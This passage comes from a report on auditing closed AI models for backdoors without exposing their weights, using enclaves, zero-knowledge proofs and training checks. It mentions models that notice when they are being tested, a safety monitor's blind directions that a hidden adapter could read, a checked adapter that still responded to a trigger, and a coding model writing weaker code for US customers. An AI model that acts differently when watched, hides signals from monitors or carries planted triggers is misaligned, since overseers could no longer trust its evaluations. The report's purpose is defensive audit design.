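Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the processor without the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave reduced the speed by only about a tenth. The prototype could still produce 2,100 replies of 300 tokens each in about four days. With homomorphic encryption, the same work would take a single A100 almost two years.

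The compression is a bigger problem for the agency. The developer can compress the model inside an enclave, which then signs a statement that the small model came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the small model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full one. But the signature proves only how the developer made the small model, not that the two models behave alike, least of all on the rare inputs that might trigger a backdoor. To be safe, the agency should run whichever version the auditor tested.

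Everyone also has to trust the maker of the enclave, here Amazon. The parties could run the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each user can choose which signature to believe. But each enclave would then hold the weights and the test data, so breaking any one of them would leak both. The design also relies on encrypted memory to stop physical attacks. TEE.fail has since undermined that assumption for the Intel and AMD systems that Schnabl and colleagues suggest as alternatives.

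### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. The main aim was to keep the test questions out of future training data, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that keeping the questions secret also stops a developer from training its model to behave safely only on the tests.

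This time, both sides had something real to protect. Google supplied the model, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these reserve prompts before, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, written to elicit content harmful specifically in Singapore.

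Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the code for the test.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed statement of its software and checks it.
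4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions.
5. Each party uploads its code and its secret material.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

The enclave ran on one H100 GPU and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the uploads and approvals. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and judged them itself. Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

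Step 6 is harder when the code is secret too. Google may not want AVERI to read the code that runs Gemini, but AVERI doesn't want to approve code that might send AVERI's prompts to Google. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A party can hide parts of its program, and the enclave certifies that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. No function on the list can send data over a network, so the hidden parts can't either.

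### Where Google still had to be trusted

That solution wasn't fully available for Gemini. Google's code used proprietary components, and the team decided that replacing them with open ones would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or have the enclave check all of it against the list. It went ahead knowing that it had to trust Google, the company it was testing, about some of the code that handled its secret prompts.

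The next safeguard is the operating system, which can restrict what any program sends out. Google publishes the source code for the one used here and the measurements a correct copy should produce, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody else can build an identical copy, because the process uses Google's private signing keys. AVERI could therefore confirm that the enclave was running the system Google had released, but couldn't confirm for itself that this system matched the published source.

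Even the first of those checks relied on Google, whose services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator can in principle check the chip maker's signature directly, but here AVERI might not have known if Google's service had wrongly reported that everything matched.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, which is reassuring if neither has much to gain. In this evaluation, the cloud company, Google, was also the developer. It controlled the building, the operating system and the service that verified them. Trask is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and it would have had to deceive several partners to do so. But AVERI's protection rested partly on Google's honesty, as it would have under an ordinary contract.

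Google could fix all three weaknesses without new science. It could rewrite the proprietary components, change how it builds the operating system, and let someone else verify the attestation. Trask and colleagues say they plan to return to these problems. They now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, as in 2024. They hope checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

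### From prompts to internals

All three projects used black-box testing, in which evaluators send prompts to a model and examine the answers. Bucknall and colleagues regard the evaluator's privacy as the more neglected half of the problem, and the Gemini evaluation made progress on it. But the agency already has that privacy in its own data centre, so it would gain more from an enclave that let it use probes or fine-tuning.

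One reason to want those tools is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with this, including when governments buy models for high-stakes work. It mentions steering, one of the tools tried on the biased clinical models, which changes the activations h at some layer to

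h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with some idea, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. If v represents "this is a test", a negative α may make the model act as if it weren't being tested, so the evaluator can see whether it still behaves well. This requires write access to the activations, which an ordinary enclave prevents.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way for outside evaluators to study a model's internals without getting its weights. An enclave holds the model, and evaluators use a standard interface to request analytical signals from inside the model. Everything they request passes through a controlled exit, which limits how much someone could learn about the weights. Developers could choose among three arrangements that divide trust differently. The paper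 describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface is a detailed design that still has to be built and tested.

A small trial suggests that this is feasible. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has a similar design that covers steering, input gradients, recording activations, and tracking which specialised parts of a model handle each token. Pour Demain and Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, ran the UK AI Security Institute's interpretability software on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight H200 GPUs. The enclave added 33–38% to the running time, according to Tinfoil's account of the trial, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

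This is more than the 5–7% they expect for ordinary use, and the interpretability software is the reason. GPUs normally avoid most of the delay from an enclave by replaying a recorded sequence of commands for each token. The software can't copy out activations during a replay, so it makes the processor send every command separately. In another set of runs, McCann-Sayles and Verma measured each part of the delay:

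| How the model ran | Without enclave | With enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands, no interpretability software | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| Separate commands, no interpretability software | 1.589 s | 2.114 s |
| Separate commands, with interpretability software | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

The 38% compares the two figures in the last row. A white-box test in the enclave takes nearly five times as long as ordinary use outside an enclave. Most of that slowdown comes from using separate commands instead of recorded ones, which would also slow an auditor who had a readable copy of the model. The auditor could save time by using separate commands only for the layers under study.

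Tinfoil stands to benefit from a good result. The trial measured whether the tools run and how fast, and McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to extract the weights through the interface. Developers have also been slow to offer audits of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place, and Brundage and colleagues describe outsiders' access to model internals as highly limited.

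### How much can leave before the weights do

Controlling what leaves the enclave is the hardest part of these designs, because every useful measurement reveals something about the weights, and some reveal far more than others.

Suppose the whole model were a single weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

An auditor who sees only y needs d queries to work out all the weights. But the gradient of y with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂, …, w_d), so a single gradient reveals the entire model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, describes a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of h units. Under certain assumptions, about h log h gradients are enough to recover the network, while answers alone would take on the order of dh queries. With 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is a few hundred gradients compared with 100,000 answers,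 ignoring constants. The result doesn't apply directly to a language model with dozens of layers, but it is a good reason to limit input gradients more strictly than answers.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that output probabilities carry more information per query than a bare answer, which makes it easier to train a copy of a model. The grey-box access that Sun and colleagues used to find poisoned tasks therefore increases the risk that someone will copy the developer's model, even though it reveals no weights.

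The developer can get a firmer guarantee by limiting the total data that leaves the enclave. B bits can distinguish at most 2ᴮ possibilities, however the auditor chooses the tests. One megabyte of results about Llama-3-8B can hold at most one part in 16,000 of the 16-gigabyte model file. An approximate copy of the model would take less than 16 gigabytes, so the developer should set the limit well below that size.

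Raw activations would use up such an allowance almost at once. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, which adds up to about 260 kilobytes per token, so a one-megabyte allowance covers the activations for three tokens. Without a limit, an auditor could record activations for 500 prompts of 128 tokens each and leave with more data than the weights contain. The auditor might still be unable to reconstruct the weights, but the size of the data would no longer rule it out.

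Many audits don't need to export activations from the enclave. With the sleeper-agent probe, for example, the enclave could release only a two-byte score for each prompt, or two kilobytes for 1,000 prompts. The enclave could also fine-tune a temporary copy of the model, report how its test scores changed and delete it. An auditor could therefore use fine-tuning, the method that did best in the sandbagging game, and learn very little about the weights, provided that the model can be fine-tuned at all.

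Exploratory audits are harder to run in an enclave than targeted ones, because an auditor who doesn't know what to look for wants to see a lot of raw data. Tlaie and Farrell suggest limiting both the number of queries and the speed at which data can leave, which would slow down honest auditors as well as thieves. An AI investigator inside the enclave might avoid this problem by reading as many activations as it needed and sending out only a short report, but the developer and the auditor would both have to trust it.

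The limit on volume also protects large secrets better than small ones. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. That number fits into a few bytes, so to protect it, the developer has to check what the results contain as well as how long they are.

That brings back the problem of secret code. The approved list in the Gemini evaluation stops hidden code from sending data over a network, but in a white-box audit, the results themselves leave the enclave. A dishonest auditor could use only permitted arithmetic to write a "probe" whose scores are the model's weights, listed in order. The developer could catch this by reading the program, but would then learn what the auditor looks for and could train the next version to pass. If the auditor keeps its methods secret, the developer has to rely on a strict limit on the results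 instead.

### Is the running model the one that passed?

This effort is wasted if the agency then runs a different model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the usual form of the problem, in which an auditor certifies a model before release and afterwards neither the auditor nor the users can tell whether the released version is the same.

Some researchers try to identify the model from its answers. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) builds a behavioural fingerprint from a set of test tasks and compares it with that of a known copy, but presents the result as evidence about behaviour, not proof of which weights are running. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing methods of this kind either accuse honest providers who have only made permitted changes to how they run a model, or miss models derived from the claimed one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel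 Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that related models may differ only subtly, and that a provider can easily hide the difference by changing the prompt or editing the answers.

Fingerprints would be little help against a backdoor, which is the agency's biggest worry. A backdoored version of the audited model would give the same answers to every prompt without the trigger, so its fingerprints would match.

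The agency needs Schnabl and colleagues' final step, in which the enclave refuses to load weights that don't match the audit. An isolated data centre can't consult a public log, but someone could bring in the relevant statement on a disk. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a public agency that uses AI to assess funding applications. The enclave signs each assessment, and an outsider can compare the enclave's attestation with a public list that contains the approved model's hash, so the funding agency doesn't have to reveal the model.

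The agency should compare measurements of the software as well as hashes of the weights, because in y = f(x; θ) the hash fixes θ but not f. A developer could leave the weights alone and add a few lines to the surrounding program that change its answers after a certain date. The software measurements won't match if the auditor used white-box tools, because an auditing program has functions that the everyday program lacks and may send commands to the GPU differently. Someone then has to read both programs and confirm that they perform the same calculation, which would be impossible for an outsider if they contained proprietary components like Google's.

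Permitted changes also break the link between the audit and the model. If the agency fine-tunes the model on its own paperwork, the hash no longer matches and the audit no longer applies.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that public logs of attestations and code let auditors check later what an enclave service was running on a given day. These logs help only if someone examines them. Miller also reports that a marketplace for AI models recently disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three apparently runs models only in enclaves.

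The link between audit and use would be most secure if the weights were part of the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, describes chips with the weights fused into the metal. The agency could not swap or retrain those weights. MIRI considers this possible in theory but too rigid for an industry that releases new models so often, because each version would need its own specially manufactured chip.

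With ordinary enclaves, the proof that two hashes match is trustworthy only if the chip's signing key stays secret, and someone with physical access to the machine could steal that key. A dishonest developer hosting the audit in its own building could use the key to sign a report saying that the tests ran on the delivered weights when they ran on cleaner ones. An agency hosting the audit could use it to obtain the weights.

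## Proving facts about hidden weights and how they were trained

A developer can also prove a statement about its weights mathematically, so the agency doesn't have to trust a chip's signing key. The developer does the calculation and produces the proof, and the agency can check it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Researchers have built such proofs for models with billions of parameters, but only for narrow statements.

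### Committing to weights, then proving a score

Suppose the developer won't hand over θ, and the agency wants to know how the model scores on a test that the agency wrote. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe an exchange that fits this case:

1. The two sides agree on the architecture f and on a formula L for the score.
2. The developer publishes a commitment c, calculated from θ and a secret random number.
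3. The agency chooses the test questions S and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model and returns the score v, with a proof that v = L(f(S; θ)) for the θ in the commitment.
5. The agency checks the proof.

Nobody can feasibly work out the weights θ from the commitment c, and the developer can't feasibly find other weights that fit the same c. The developer commits before seeing the questions, so it can't train the model on them first.

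The agency can't repeat the calculation in step 4 because it doesn't have θ. But most of a model's work consists of very long sums, and there is a way to check a sum without adding it up. For example, if h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 11. Suppose the developer claims it is 12.

The agency asks for the total over y only, as a formula in x. The true formula is h(x, 0) + h(x, 1) = 2 + 7x, which is 2 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1, for a total of 11. To support its claim of 12, the developer has to send a different formula, such as 2 + 8x. The agency then picks a random value for x, say 5. The developer's formula gives 42 and the true one gives 37, so the developer has to defend a false claim about a shorter sum. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the developer escapes having to do this only if the agency happens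 to pick that one point out of about 10⁷⁶ possible numbers.

Each round removes one variable, and a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. At the end, the agency checks a single value against the commitment. In a zero-knowledge version, the developer also uses random numbers to mask the formulas it sends, so they reveal nothing about the weights.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues report that proving a score on one 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds. Making the commitment takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer does this only once per model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds. Checking a proof takes less than half a second in every case. These figures are estimates, because the researchers timed the separate operations on made-up numbers and added up the results. For the 13-billion-parameter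 model, proving the results of a test with 500 questions of that length would take about 18 hours, which is reasonable for an audit on delivery.

The developer sees the questions in step 3, so the agency can't use them again on the next version. The proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to whole-number steps, so the agency would have to run that copy or accept that its model might behave differently from the copy on rare inputs. The agency also needs to know that the model it received is the one in the commitment. An enclave could recompute c from the weights it loads, but the agency would then have to trust the chip again.

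### From image classifiers to language models

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, an early system for proofs of this kind that worked on much smaller models. The developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights and that an audit function chosen by the user gives a certain result. For an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds to prove and 10 milliseconds to check.

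The researchers also estimated what some complete audits would cost. For $108, a developer could prove that none of 1,020 flower photographs in its training set closely resembled a copyright holder's picture. Estimating whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film would cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. Finding out how the recommender would have behaved after different training would cost $8,456, because the developer would have to prove two training runs.

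Later systems handle language models:

| System | Model | Parameters | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One training step on one image | 328 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 | 10 million | One training step | 882 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 124 million | One run on 64 tokens | 148 s |
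| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Largest size studied | 13 billion | A score on 512 tokens | 131 s (estimate) |

The times are only roughly comparable because the machines differ. The zkGPT figure comes from *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), which ran zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. Running the model itself on that machine took less than a tenth of a second, and the proof took about 1,600 times as long. The proof also used 240 gigabytes of memory, rising to 532 for 256 tokens. Sanjaya and colleagues made the proof up to 6.8 times faster by dividing it into parts that different processors can work on at once. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), recent systems can prove a whole generated answer together instead of starting again for each token. Even so, in April 2026 *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called such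 proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Some checks need much less computation but give up some secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only a few of them for inspection. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. But each check also discloses the weights that connect the revealed values, so a customer who asked for enough checks could gradually collect the model's weights.

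Proofs of individual answers mainly protect customers whose model runs on someone else's machines. The agency runs its own copy, and only someone who knows the weights can produce the proof. The agency would therefore benefit more from a few proofs at delivery. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits, and sampling or enclaves for a constant stream of requests.

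### An add-on that reads only what a monitor can see

A test score is only indirect evidence of safety. In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) prove something more directly related to hidden behaviour. They consider a company that publishes an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a public model behaves. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to one of the model's matrices. Matrix A determines what the adapter reads from the model's activations, and B what it writes back.

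Suppose the recipient runs a safety monitor that receives only Mh, where h is the model's activations and M is a fixed matrix. If h has more dimensions than the monitor can distinguish, some changes δ to h satisfy Mδ = 0, and the monitor can't detect them however it analyses Mh. An adapter that reads those directions could respond to a signal the monitor can't detect. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and a monitor that tracks how one attention head selects the tokens it attends to misses 640 of them.

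Reading a blind direction isn't a sign of bad intent. Dahlem and Vieira found that an honestly trained adapter had 88% of its strength in the blind directions and a random one had 91%. Instead of searching for suspicious adapters, they have the publisher build one that can't read those directions at all. The publisher chooses A so that, for some matrix C,

A = CM

Any change the monitor can't see then has no effect on the adapter, because BAδ = BCMδ = 0.

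For example, suppose the activations consist of three numbers and the monitor reads the first two. An adapter with A = (2, 5, 0) passes because C = (2, 5) produces it. An adapter with A = (2, 5, 7) fails because it also reads the third number, and no choice of C can produce the 7.

The publisher commits to A and C and keeps both secret from the person checking the proof. The commitment determines ten random vectors r, and the publisher proves that (A − CM)r = 0 for each. If A did not equal CM, the proof would pass with probability about 2⁻¹³⁰. The person checking computes M from the public model, so the publisher can't substitute a monitor that captures less.

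For one layer of a GPT-2-sized model, producing the proof took 6.4 seconds, or 48 seconds when it was also tied to the secret commitment. Checking it took 96 to 347 milliseconds. A full set of proofs for GPT-2's 12 layers took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to check. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, but the researchers used it only to measure how much various monitors would miss.

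On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters restricted to reading a quarter of the dimensions kept 98–99% of the benefit of an unrestricted one. However, the public model also reads directions that the monitor doesn't cover, and the adapter's proof doesn't change that. The best monitor reduced this uncovered reading to zero, while a randomly chosen monitor of the same size left 89% of it.

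ServeGuard doesn't suit a sealed model like the agency's, because the recipient has to calculate M from a public base model. It excludes only one kind of hidden channel in one part of each layer, and it assumes that the monitor tracks the right things. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passed every check and still reacted seven times as strongly to a trigger prompt as to other prompts. The adapter read the trigger through directions the monitor covered, so to catch it, someone would have had to recognise the trigger in the monitor's data.

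The secrecy is also limited, because the publisher releases B openly and whoever runs the adapter has A as well. An agency that ran it could use ordinary arithmetic to confirm that A = CM. The zero-knowledge proof is more useful to a regulator who wants to check the adapter without receiving it.

### Did these weights come from that data?

Training records might expose a backdoor hidden in the weights. But a developer could disclose clean code and clean data, then deliver weights trained on something else. The agency could try to repeat the training, but this would cost about as much as the original run. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the repeat might not match the delivered weights exactly even if the developer was honest.

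One way to check how a model was trained is to repeat only part of the training. In a method called Proof-of-Learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and records which data it used between them, and a verifier reruns some of those stretches. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers later found ways to fake such records with less computation than honest training requires. The verifier also sees the weights, which the developer wanted to keep hidden.

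A zero-knowledge proof would keep the weights secret, but proving training is much harder than proving a test score because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters, so a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. *OVIG* (2026) still describes such proofs as resource-intensive and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

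Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it changes only a small adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced zero-knowledge proofs for this case. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to prove, without revealing the training examples, that the developer used only permitted data, skipped no updates and kept to the agreed settings.

Another recent approach combines quick tests of the model's behaviour during training with occasional reruns. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tried it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It can show whether a training run used or left out a particular piece of data. But checking that the run left out a known text isn't enough for an agency worried about poisoning, which needs to know that the run used only the data the developer disclosed.

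### Spot checks and signed training records

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses enclaves to check fine-tuning without revealing the weights. Its system, AFTUNE, is for a customer who supplies training data to the owner of a closed model. AFTUNE divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. While training the model on ordinary GPUs, the owner saves the values at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of those values.

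Afterwards, the customer chooses some blocks. An enclave on the provider's machines reruns them, compares the results with the saved values and reports whether they match. The provider has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will choose.

For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, this added 11–28% to the training time, depending on the size of the blocks. Rechecking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. If the customer checks a fraction π of the blocks and the provider has tampered with k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

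1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

A provider that skips half the training steps affects half the blocks in the grid. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 training examples, checking 5% of the blocks would catch this 99.3% of the time. But if the provider alters a tenth of the parameters at a single step, it may affect only one block, and in that case checking half the grid catches it half the time. A planted backdoor could be that small, so a customer worried about one should check every block. The paper's probabilities fit a grid of 144 blocks for this run, so checking them all one after another, at about 48 seconds each, would take just under two hours.

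The enclave has to allow for small rounding differences between chips, which might let a provider hide an alteration. Jin and colleagues found that successful tampering with the weights required changes far larger than the rounding errors. When they checked the model's answers instead of its training, the rounding errors from low-precision arithmetic were large enough to hide an attack, so they recommend higher precision for checking answers.

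AFTUNE could help if the agency wanted a developer to fine-tune an audited model on the agency's paperwork. Fine-tuning would change the model's hash, but AFTUNE's checks could show that the new weights came from the audited model and the agency's own data. The checks would not show whether the original model was clean, because AFTUNE takes that model as its trusted starting point.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, put the whole job inside an enclave, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For training, the enclave signs a statement of the form

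model = Train(data, settings, architecture, tokenizer)

with a hash of each item. (The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.) Similar statements cover fine-tuning, test scores and individual answers, and anyone can link them by matching hashes. A chain of statements could show which data went into a model, what score it then achieved and that a certain answer came from it.

Large datasets don't fit in the enclave's memory, so training reads examples from a disk that the machine's operator could alter. PAL\*M hashes each example with its position number as training reads it, then multiplies the hashes together. The product changes if any example is altered, but it doesn't depend on the order in which they are read, so training can read them in random order. This added about 24 minutes to a GPT-2 training run of almost seven hours, and less than four minutes to a four-hour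 fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B.

Both systems assume that nobody can break the enclave, and PAL\*M explicitly excludes physical attacks. It uses Intel's TDX, and the TEE.fail researchers showed that someone with physical access to a TDX machine could steal signing keys. A developer normally trains a model in its own building, so a dishonest one could use a stolen key to sign a false training record. Developers also train their largest models across many machines, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave for future work.

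### Nobody can write down "safe" as a formula

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclave signatures guarantee that a stated calculation gave a stated result, which makes them well suited to proving some properties of a model. Allen and colleagues describe a system that proves a decision tree's training respected a fairness constraint, and Liang and colleagues' method can prove how much a model's error differs between two groups of people.

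The developer cannot prove a safety statement such as "for every prompt x, the answer f(x; θ) is harmless", because there is no formula for "harmless". The developer could have a second model judge the answers and prove what verdicts it gave, but the agency would then be exposed to that model's mistakes and have to trust whoever trained it.

Proving a claim about every prompt is just as difficult. A proof of a test score covers only the prompts in the test, which probably don't include a backdoor's trigger. ServeGuard's proof does cover every input, because the relation A = CM is simple enough that one check covers all activations. Nobody has found a comparable relation for the behaviour of a whole language model. Liang and colleagues warn that their own certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety".

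A proof that the weights came from a certain dataset doesn't show that the dataset was clean, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list poisoned data among the things ZKAudit can't catch. A developer might also plant an undetectable backdoor through the random numbers used in training. ZKAudit removes one opportunity to do this by taking the order of the training examples from a public source of randomness, but any random starting weights would need the same protection.

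The agency can still ask for proof of a narrower claim, such as that every score from a sleeper-agent probe stayed below a threshold on a chosen set of prompts. The agency wouldn't have to trust the developer's word or a chip, as it would if it ran the same test on encrypted weights or in an enclave. But the developer would have to see the prompts and the probe, so the agency couldn't safely reuse them.

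The developer also has to agree to each question. As Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out, an audit function could output the training data, and a developer would probably refuse to run one that did. The agency therefore has to negotiate its questions in advance, which again makes exploratory audits difficult.

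## Who audits, and whom the recipient must trust

An auditor who can see the weights can investigate anything that looks odd, without having to agree on every question with the developer in advance. The developer could therefore show the weights to an outside auditor but not to the agency, and the agency could rely on the auditor's conclusions. How much the agency gains depends on what the auditor sees and whether the agency has good reason to believe the auditor's report.

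### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence their findings deserve:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
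| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's statements | Also something about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper checks, with fewer assumptions | More about all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

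The agency mainly worries that the developer has hidden something. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule that out, and nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit. At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on what the developer provides, and a developer willing to plant a backdoor would presumably lie about it. The lower levels are more useful against carelessness. For instance, if an outsider has slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the developer wants to find them too and has little reason to mislead the auditor.

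Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to much more than the weights, including training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. This access could help against the backdoors that inspection provably can't find, because an auditor could ask which employees chose the random numbers, or who could alter the training run without a colleague noticing.

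To protect the most sensitive material, a company could show it only to some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Or an AI system could read the material and give the auditors a summary, though they would then have to trust that system.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about an online service that its developer keeps adjusting might lapse within days or weeks. The agency's copy doesn't change by itself, so a finding about its weights should last until the agency fine-tunes or replaces the model.

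### What outside evaluators get to see

Most outside assessments today use only public information and products that anyone can access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers who allow more access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. So a customer who learns that outsiders tested a model often can't tell whether those testers saw its weights.

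Government institutes have tested many closed models. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers. Neither fact shows how closely the evaluators could examine the models. Private evaluators include METR, which measures what models can do, and Apollo Research, whose call for white-box access suggests that evaluators don't routinely get it.

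Evaluators who test a model before release typically receive a checkpoint saved partway through development. The developer may keep training the model afterwards, so a good report on the checkpoint is weak evidence about the agency's copy.

Developers have real reasons for caution. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of letting outsiders in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
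- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of confidential material
- compromise of the evaluator's login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

They rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending queries to working with the model's internals, training data or computing infrastructure. They also propose technical, procedural and contractual protections and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The protections follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that someone will break in.

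An auditor who can write to the weights could plant a backdoor in a clean model, which should worry the agency as well as the developer. The developer can guard against this by giving the auditor a separate copy that never ships. Time limits are harder to compromise on because they can cut an audit short. In the sandbagging game, for example, the blue team ran out of time before trying its most useful method on one of the models.

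Google paid for the RUSI work, though the workshops behind it included evaluators and academics as well as AI companies. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. An agency that sent its own inspectors to the developer would need separate rules.

### When anyone can inspect the weights

The risk of theft disappears when a developer publishes the weights, as several Chinese companies do. A government that distrusts such a model can download it and audit it with any white-box method. According to Hurel and colleagues, since 2025 CAISI's mandate has included looking for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.

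Published government tests of Chinese models don't necessarily look for anything hidden. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the model's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. An evaluator can measure this ability by prompting the model, but a low score is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

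A finding about another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, is closer to the agency's concern. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the prompt described the customer as a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. The sleeper agents had a similar flaw, but theirs was deliberate and much more obvious.

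A difference of this size is easy to miss. Suppose 30% of the programs written for the Chinese customer had security holes, compared with about 36% for the American one. A tester would need roughly 1,000 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would first have to think of comparing the two. A tester who found the difference still couldn't tell from it whether anyone had planted it, since a model could also pick up such a bias from its training data. A researcher with the weights could look for what causes the bias inside the model, but might still be unable to tell whether it was intentional.

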